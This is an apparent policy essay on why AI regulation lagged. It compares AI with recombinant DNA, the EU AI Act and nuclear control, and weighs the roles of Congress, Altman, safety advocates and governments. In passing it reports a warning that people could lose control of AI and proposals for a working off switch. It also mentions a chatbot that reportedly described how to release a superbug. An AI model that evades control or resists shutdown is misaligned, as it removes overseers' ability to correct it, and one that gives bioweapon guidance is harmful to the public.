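People who think early action could have worked often cite recombinant DNA, the technique of combining DNA from different organisms. In 1974, biologists who worried about its dangers began a voluntary moratorium on some experiments. In February 1975 they met lawyers and physicians at Asilomar, where AI researchers also agreed on their principles in 2017. They proposed stricter precautions for experiments they judged riskier, and ruled out those that nobody could yet contain. These decisions became the basis for official US guidelines a year later, according to *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems* (Greenspon, 2020). The government began relaxing the guidelines in the late 1970s as experiments turned out safer than people had feared.

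This is an impressive example of acting early and correcting course, but several things made it easier. The field was small, and the guidelines bound laboratories that received federal grants, which covered most researchers because they depended on public money. Companies complied only voluntarily, but there were hardly any of them. Genentech, the first major one, was founded about two months before the guidelines appeared. Laboratories could also contain dangerous microbes by using sealed cabinets and weakened bacteria, while AI developers make money by giving millions of people access to their products.

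Paul Berg, who helped organise the 1975 meeting, drew a lesson from it in *Nature* in 2008. He wrote that scientists at publicly funded institutions should work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the research. By that standard, the best time to set rules for AI had arguably passed by 2016, when Google, Facebook and OpenAI already employed many of the leading researchers.

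Even so, Congress did not pass a federal statute on recombinant DNA, though it considered several bills in 1977. That year the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed binding rules that covered companies as well. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so early local law evidently did not drive the industry away.

Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues (2021), in *Accountability in AI*, found that AI regulation moved from general principles to proposed EU law about twice as fast as data protection had. That speed, which they attributed partly to scandals and public concern, is evidence against the view that Europe was unusually slow. In one 2018 survey, 84% of Americans agreed that AI needed careful management.

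How much faster the EU regulated AI than data protection depends on which dates one compares. The OECD issued principles on data protection in 1980 and on AI in 2019. The Commission proposed a data protection directive ten years after the OECD's principles on the subject, and the AI Act two years after, which makes the AI process five times as fast. Counted from the same principles, adoption took 15 years for the directive and five for the act, so AI was three times as fast. The directive applied in practice from 1998, after 18 years, and the rules for high-risk AI are due to apply in December 2027, after about eight and a half, which would make AI about twice as fast.

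All three figures make the comparison too favourable to AI, because data protection law began before the OECD published its principles. Hesse and France had already passed binding laws by 1980, whereas no country had a comparable law on AI by 2019. AI also changed much more between 2019 and 2024 than record-keeping did in the 1980s, and a fair comparison would take that into account. Percy and colleagues worried about haste rather than delay, because they thought the quick move to law increased the risk of ineffective regulation. They also doubted that anyone could ever be sure whether early rules had helped or harmed AI. The EU's later revisions to the act make their worry about haste look reasonable.

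### If Altman's duty had become law in 2016

If Congress had enacted the most practical part of Altman's proposal in 2016, every group in the United States working towards general AI would have shown a small federal office twice a year what its systems could do, without revealing its methods.

In its first two years, the office would mostly have seen AI programs playing games. In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat a professional player at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and that December DeepMind announced a program that had learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Officials might well have concluded that AI was very good at games and not much else. They could have recommended rules for the wrong kind of system, as the European Parliament did with robots.

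The office would probably have missed the transformer, the design on which GPT-2, GPT-3 and most later language models are based. Google researchers published it in June 2017, mainly as a better way to translate, so Google would have had no obvious reason to show it to an office concerned with general AI. Google would not have had to explain the design anyway.

The duty would have been most useful in 2019. Officials could have tested the full version of GPT-2 in February, nine months before the public could, and judged for themselves whether it was as dangerous as OpenAI feared. They might also have seen GPT-3 before OpenAI described it in May 2020. By then they would have seen OpenAI's language models go from a few plausible sentences to passable articles in about two years. But OpenAI published so much that anyone who read its papers could have followed most of this.

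A company can demonstrate only what it knows its model can do. Some of GPT-3's abilities became clear only after outsiders experimented with it, and researchers did not show until 2022 how much better large models reason when asked to work step by step. Officials also could not have seen how much computation mattered unless companies had been required to report how much they used. The duty to demonstrate models would have revealed nothing about hiring software, credit scores or SyRI, which were already affecting people and were unrelated to general AI.

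By the end of 2020, the office would have known only a little more than a diligent reader of research papers. But it would have had experienced staff and a legal right of access, which became much more valuable as the companies grew secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, its training methods and the amount of computation used, citing both competition and safety. The White House officials had warned of such secrecy in 2016. An office created that year could have obtained access to GPT-4 without OpenAI's consent.

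## Who is held responsible for the delay

No president or Congress created such an office, and people now disagree about who was at fault. In the Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei (2026) blames the White House, Congress and the leading AI companies together for making "no serious effort" to control AI. That may be fair overall, but it mixes up causing the delay, profiting from it and failing in a duty to prevent it. The trial lawyers who helped stop the driverless car bill in 2018 caused part of the delay, but they did not sell AI. Anthropic has done extremely well in a market with few rules, but it was founded in 2021, so it cannot have blocked a law before 2020. Congress had the power to legislate, and arguably a duty to seriously consider doing so, whatever companies wanted.

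### What former officials say now

Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 until January 2017, so he was a senior regulator when the White House published its AI report. *History’s message about regulating AI*, his Brookings essay from about 2019, compares Musk's warnings to a sixteenth-century vicar's fear that printing would destroy the faith. Wheeler wrote that research on human-like AI was "not progressing with the feared apocalyptic pace". He thought Musk's call for oversight was legitimate, but he likened regulating the technology itself to regulating the wind and wanted regulators to deal with its effects, such as monopolies and lost jobs.

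Wheeler is much less relaxed now. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, he criticizes the Trump administration's plans and argues that "Power does not regulate itself". In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that the White House accord lets companies decide how much oversight they get. But he still sees dangers in legislating quickly. *Governing the AI Transition* (2026) calls it "both important and risky" to legislate during a technological transition, because lawmakers tend to define the future in terms of what they already know. The European Parliament did this when it asked for a law on robots.

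Wheeler was wrong about the pace of AI, but so were most machine-learning researchers. His views on companies have been more consistent. He wrote in the earlier essay that innovators make the rules until those rules begin to harm the public interest, and he evidently thinks AI has reached that point. He probably bears little responsibility for the delay himself, since his commission had no general authority over AI.

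Karen Kornbluh, Obama's ambassador to the OECD until 2012, is harsher. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), she says the United States let the AI industry write its own safety rules while carmakers, banks and drug companies had to follow the government's. She mostly blames the Trump administration, which reversed President Biden's executive order on AI. The federal centre that tests AI models has about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the FDA spends on overseeing drugs.

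However, Kornbluh also thinks that Congress would need a new approach "no matter who was President". Expert agencies were already slow and too close to the industries they regulated, and the Supreme Court has since weakened them further. This is also a criticism of the Obama administration, though she does not say so. In 2016 the White House relied on existing agencies to adapt their rules to AI, which was risky if those agencies were already working badly.

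To give regulators a reason to avoid delay, she proposes that Congress set deadlines for safety rules, with a default rule taking effect if an agency misses one. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it banned dumping untreated waste on land unless the Environmental Protection Agency set standards in time. By contrast, nothing happened when Trump's budget office missed its deadline for AI guidance.

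Obama's recent call for federal inspectors at AI labs doesn't settle whether his earlier policy was a mistake, since someone could reasonably want inspectors for the systems of 2026 and still think light regulation suited those of 2016. His administration's decision to leave reporting voluntary is harder to defend, because the administration had itself warned about secrecy.

### Altman's changes of position

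On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that government regulation would be "critical" to reduce the risks of increasingly powerful models. He suggested safety tests, independent audits and an agency that would license the most capable systems and could revoke those licences. On 8 May 2025, he told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing powerful AI, a requirement that is hard to distinguish from the licensing he had suggested in 2023. He wanted a single, light federal framework, and argued that heavier rules could cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

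Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman in 2023, believed him when he asked the Senate for regulation. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus (2025) concludes that he probably shouldn't have. He accuses Altman of telling people what they want to hear, and points out that OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act at the same time. Marcus also blames Congress, which passed no meaningful AI regulation after the hearing and then tried to stop the states from passing their own.

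OpenAI has since changed its position again. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, says the company wants Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements based on what models can do, and will support state laws until then (Lehane, 2026). His reason is that AI has reached a new level of capability and needs new policies to match. Google asked for less. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) proposes an industry-backed body, under federal oversight, that would set safety standards and verify voluntary audits.

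Altman probably meant some of what he said in 2023, since he had made a similar proposal in 2015, before OpenAI existed and when few people in Washington were interested. A simpler explanation is that he likes regulation better when it is unlikely to take effect soon, which was true of an American agency in 2023 but not of the EU's act. His position has also followed the mood in Washington. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) observe that both political and industry leaders have "toggled back and forth" between promoting AI, trusting companies to regulate themselves and demanding strict approval before release.

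AI companies most often blame competition. When Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, it said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). Musk had told the governors much the same thing in 2017. But competition is a reason to pass a law that applies to every company. It is a good reason to oppose such a law only if foreign rivals might not have to obey it, which is why Altman's point about China matters so much to his case.

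Altman's reversal cannot explain why Congress passed no AI regulation before 2020. It probably explains only a little of what happened later, since the Senate had two years and did not come close to creating the agency he asked for.

### Did the people who warned about AI help build it?

Several people who gave early warnings also helped start the leading AI companies. Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI in December 2015. The founders of DeepMind met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that MIRI helped run. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

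Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has paid for much of the research on AI risk. Connor Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. Other critics object to warnings of an AI apocalypse. Mark O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, thinks they help the industry attract investment. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that they draw attention away from data centres and military AI while executives get rich.

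The usual reply is that someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, so it was better for careful people to be among the builders. Altman made this argument in an email to Musk in May 2015, less than three months after he had publicly called for regulation. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. He added that the new lab would "aggressively support all regulation". Anthropic has defended its existence with a similar argument.

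Some researchers still act on this view. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that people could lose control of AI very soon and most could die. He announced at the same time that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the risk, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

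Careful developers have done some good. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, and Anthropic publicly supported California's SB 53 before it passed. But the reply assumes the new companies did not make the race much faster. OpenAI's founders wanted a rival to Google, and former OpenAI employees started Anthropic as another rival. Anthropic later gave competition as its reason for dropping a safety guarantee. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Tallinn now wants a slowdown and says private investors have limited influence. If he is right, investing in careful companies no longer gives investors like him much control over what those companies do.

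All this is better evidence that advocates sped up AI than that they delayed regulation. The main criticism they deserve on regulation is that MIRI and the Future of Life Institute mostly asked for research before 2020, except on autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute did not call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models until its open letter of 2023. In 2016, few of the people most worried about AI would have supported an official who wanted a new regulator.

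Jennifer O'Connell (2026), in *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, complains that people who warn about AI never name a project or company that someone could shut down. That was a fair criticism of the Asilomar principles, but it is out of date. Kornbluh lists several specific proposals from 2026, including a ban on AI that improves itself and a requirement that the largest developers keep a working off switch.

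### Leicht's case against asking for too much

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, policy researcher Anton Leicht (2024) argues that advocates made the opposite mistake after ChatGPT appeared, by asking for more than they could get while politicians were briefly willing to listen. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and the fight left the bill's opponents better organised. Biden's executive order was in danger when Leicht was writing, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

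Leicht thinks part of the problem was that advocates wanted to regulate systems that did not exist yet. They had to describe vivid dangers to get attention, and officials remembered the worst of them. Some officials came to believe that AI could already help people make dangerous pathogens. When evidence suggested that the current risk was limited, advocates lost credibility. It is also hard to win support for laws for future systems because companies face the paperwork immediately, while the public may see no benefit for years.

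Advocates' allies also caused them trouble. An actors' union endorsed SB 1047, which let opponents portray the bill's supporters as people trying to protect their jobs from AI. In Europe, advocates mainly wanted the rules on general-purpose models but ended up defending the whole AI Act, including parts that industry and right-wing parties disliked.

Leicht would have concentrated on government institutes that test AI, like the ones Britain and the United States set up after ChatGPT. The institutes drew much less opposition than binding rules did, and they gave governments technical staff whose advice would be influential later.

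The record since then supports only part of his argument. OpenAI's own request for mandatory rules suggests he was right to expect another opening for regulation. The warnings about pathogens now look premature rather than baseless, since Kornbluh cites a biosecurity expert who said a chatbot had described to him in detail how to release a superbug. But the American institute has been less sturdy than he hoped. It has changed its name twice, and its testing is still voluntary. The veto did limited damage in California, which passed SB 53 only a year later.

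Leicht concedes that his view is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller disasters to warn people first. In that case, there might be no later opportunity to regulate that is worth waiting for. Such opportunities are also hard to plan around. Simon MacDougall, a privacy specialist quoted in IAPP's *AI risks are here* (2026), points out that the biggest shocks do not always produce new regulation, because timing, public pressure and the media's reaction also matter.

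His argument applies even better to the years before 2020, because an institute is easiest to create before anyone has organised to oppose it, and in 2016 hardly anyone had. The advocates of that time did not ask for too much, since they mostly sought grants when they could have asked for an institute.

### Government as a builder of AI

Most of these accounts assume that companies developed AI and governments failed to keep up. *How the State Built This AI Moment*, a 2023 New Atlantis essay by Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm, rejects this story, which the social scientist Sheila Jasanoff calls the "law-lag narrative". The narrative describes the pacing problem without blaming anyone for it. Doezema and Frahm compare AI to a horse that governments bred and trained and then pretended to chase.

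They point to the national AI strategies that governments began publishing around 2017. Canada wanted to spread AI through its economy, France wanted to lead Europe in research, and Britain gave tax breaks to companies working on AI. In May 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven AI research institutes, with Google, Amazon and Intel among its partners. In their reading, even the draft AI Act aimed mainly to make people confident enough to use AI and companies confident enough to build it.

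On this view, officials chose growth and wrote rules to suit it, so they were not late. The spending and investment plans of the Obama administration and the European Commission fit this view well, and the same priorities are still common. In *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a member of Canada's AI strategy task force recalls being one of only four out of thirty who focused on safety.

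But Doezema and Frahm go too far when they call ChatGPT the offspring of policymakers' "intensive breeding". Governments paid for much of the early science, but companies paid for the large models. Chesterman (2025) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that the US government spent $1.5 billion on non-military academic AI research in 2021, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone. In 2022, companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked.

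The historian Margaret O'Mara argues in *The Code* (2019), a history of Silicon Valley, that federal money, much of it military, was essential to the region's growth. But the money arrived indirectly, through universities and contractors, so entrepreneurs could believe that they had succeeded without the government. Her account complicates Thierer's claim that search engines and smartphones were "born free". They were free of most regulation, but they depended on technology that taxpayers had funded, and the government could have attached more conditions to its money.

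Participants also forget how early Congress took an interest in AI. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" on 30 November 2016, where OpenAI's Greg Brockman testified, but Marcus remembers the May 2023 hearing as the Senate's first on AI. Senator Ted Cruz chaired the 2016 hearing and also the 2025 hearing at which Altman warned against government approval. Congress's delay is harder to excuse as surprise because it had heard from OpenAI six and a half years before the 2023 hearing.

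### Power without interest

Chesterman thinks the main problem is a "catastrophic mismatch between leverage and interest". The governments and companies that could restrain AI have little wish to, because they fear losing business or influence to a rival, while those with more reason to want restraint have little power. A UN advisory body examined some of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI and found that every G7 member belonged to all of them, while more than a hundred countries belonged to none. Expertise has also moved to companies, with about 70% of new AI PhDs now going into industry, compared with about 20% two decades ago.

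This describes the talks on autonomous weapons very well. It fits American regulation less well, because the restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026 showed that the federal government had lacked the will to regulate more than the power to do so.

One of the books Chesterman reviews is by the historian Waqar Zaidi, who studied attempts to put aviation and atomic energy under international control between 1920 and 1950. That history complicates the view of people like Musk, who attribute the delay to a failure to listen. Scientists warned about the atomic bomb, and politicians listened. In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear facilities. The plan failed because the Americans and the Soviets did not trust each other. If Obama had been as alarmed as Musk in 2015, he might have faced the same difficulty with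 China.

Rivalry does not always prevent agreement. A book by Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, describes how American presidents balanced military needs against cooperation during the space race. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, only ten years after the first satellite. Leaders therefore had some choice, and claiming that the system made agreement impossible is a weak excuse for the most powerful of them.

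How much blame political leaders deserve depends on what they had a duty to do. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that they "have a duty to listen" when the scientists building a technology say it threatens humanity. The Obama White House did fairly well by that standard, since it asked for comments and leading scientific groups told it that the alarm came largely from outsiders. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

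Warnings about AI now come from inside the industry, so officials cannot dismiss them as the views of outsiders. In July 2026, senior employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI, Democracy Now! reported. They wrote that society might need the option to gain more time.
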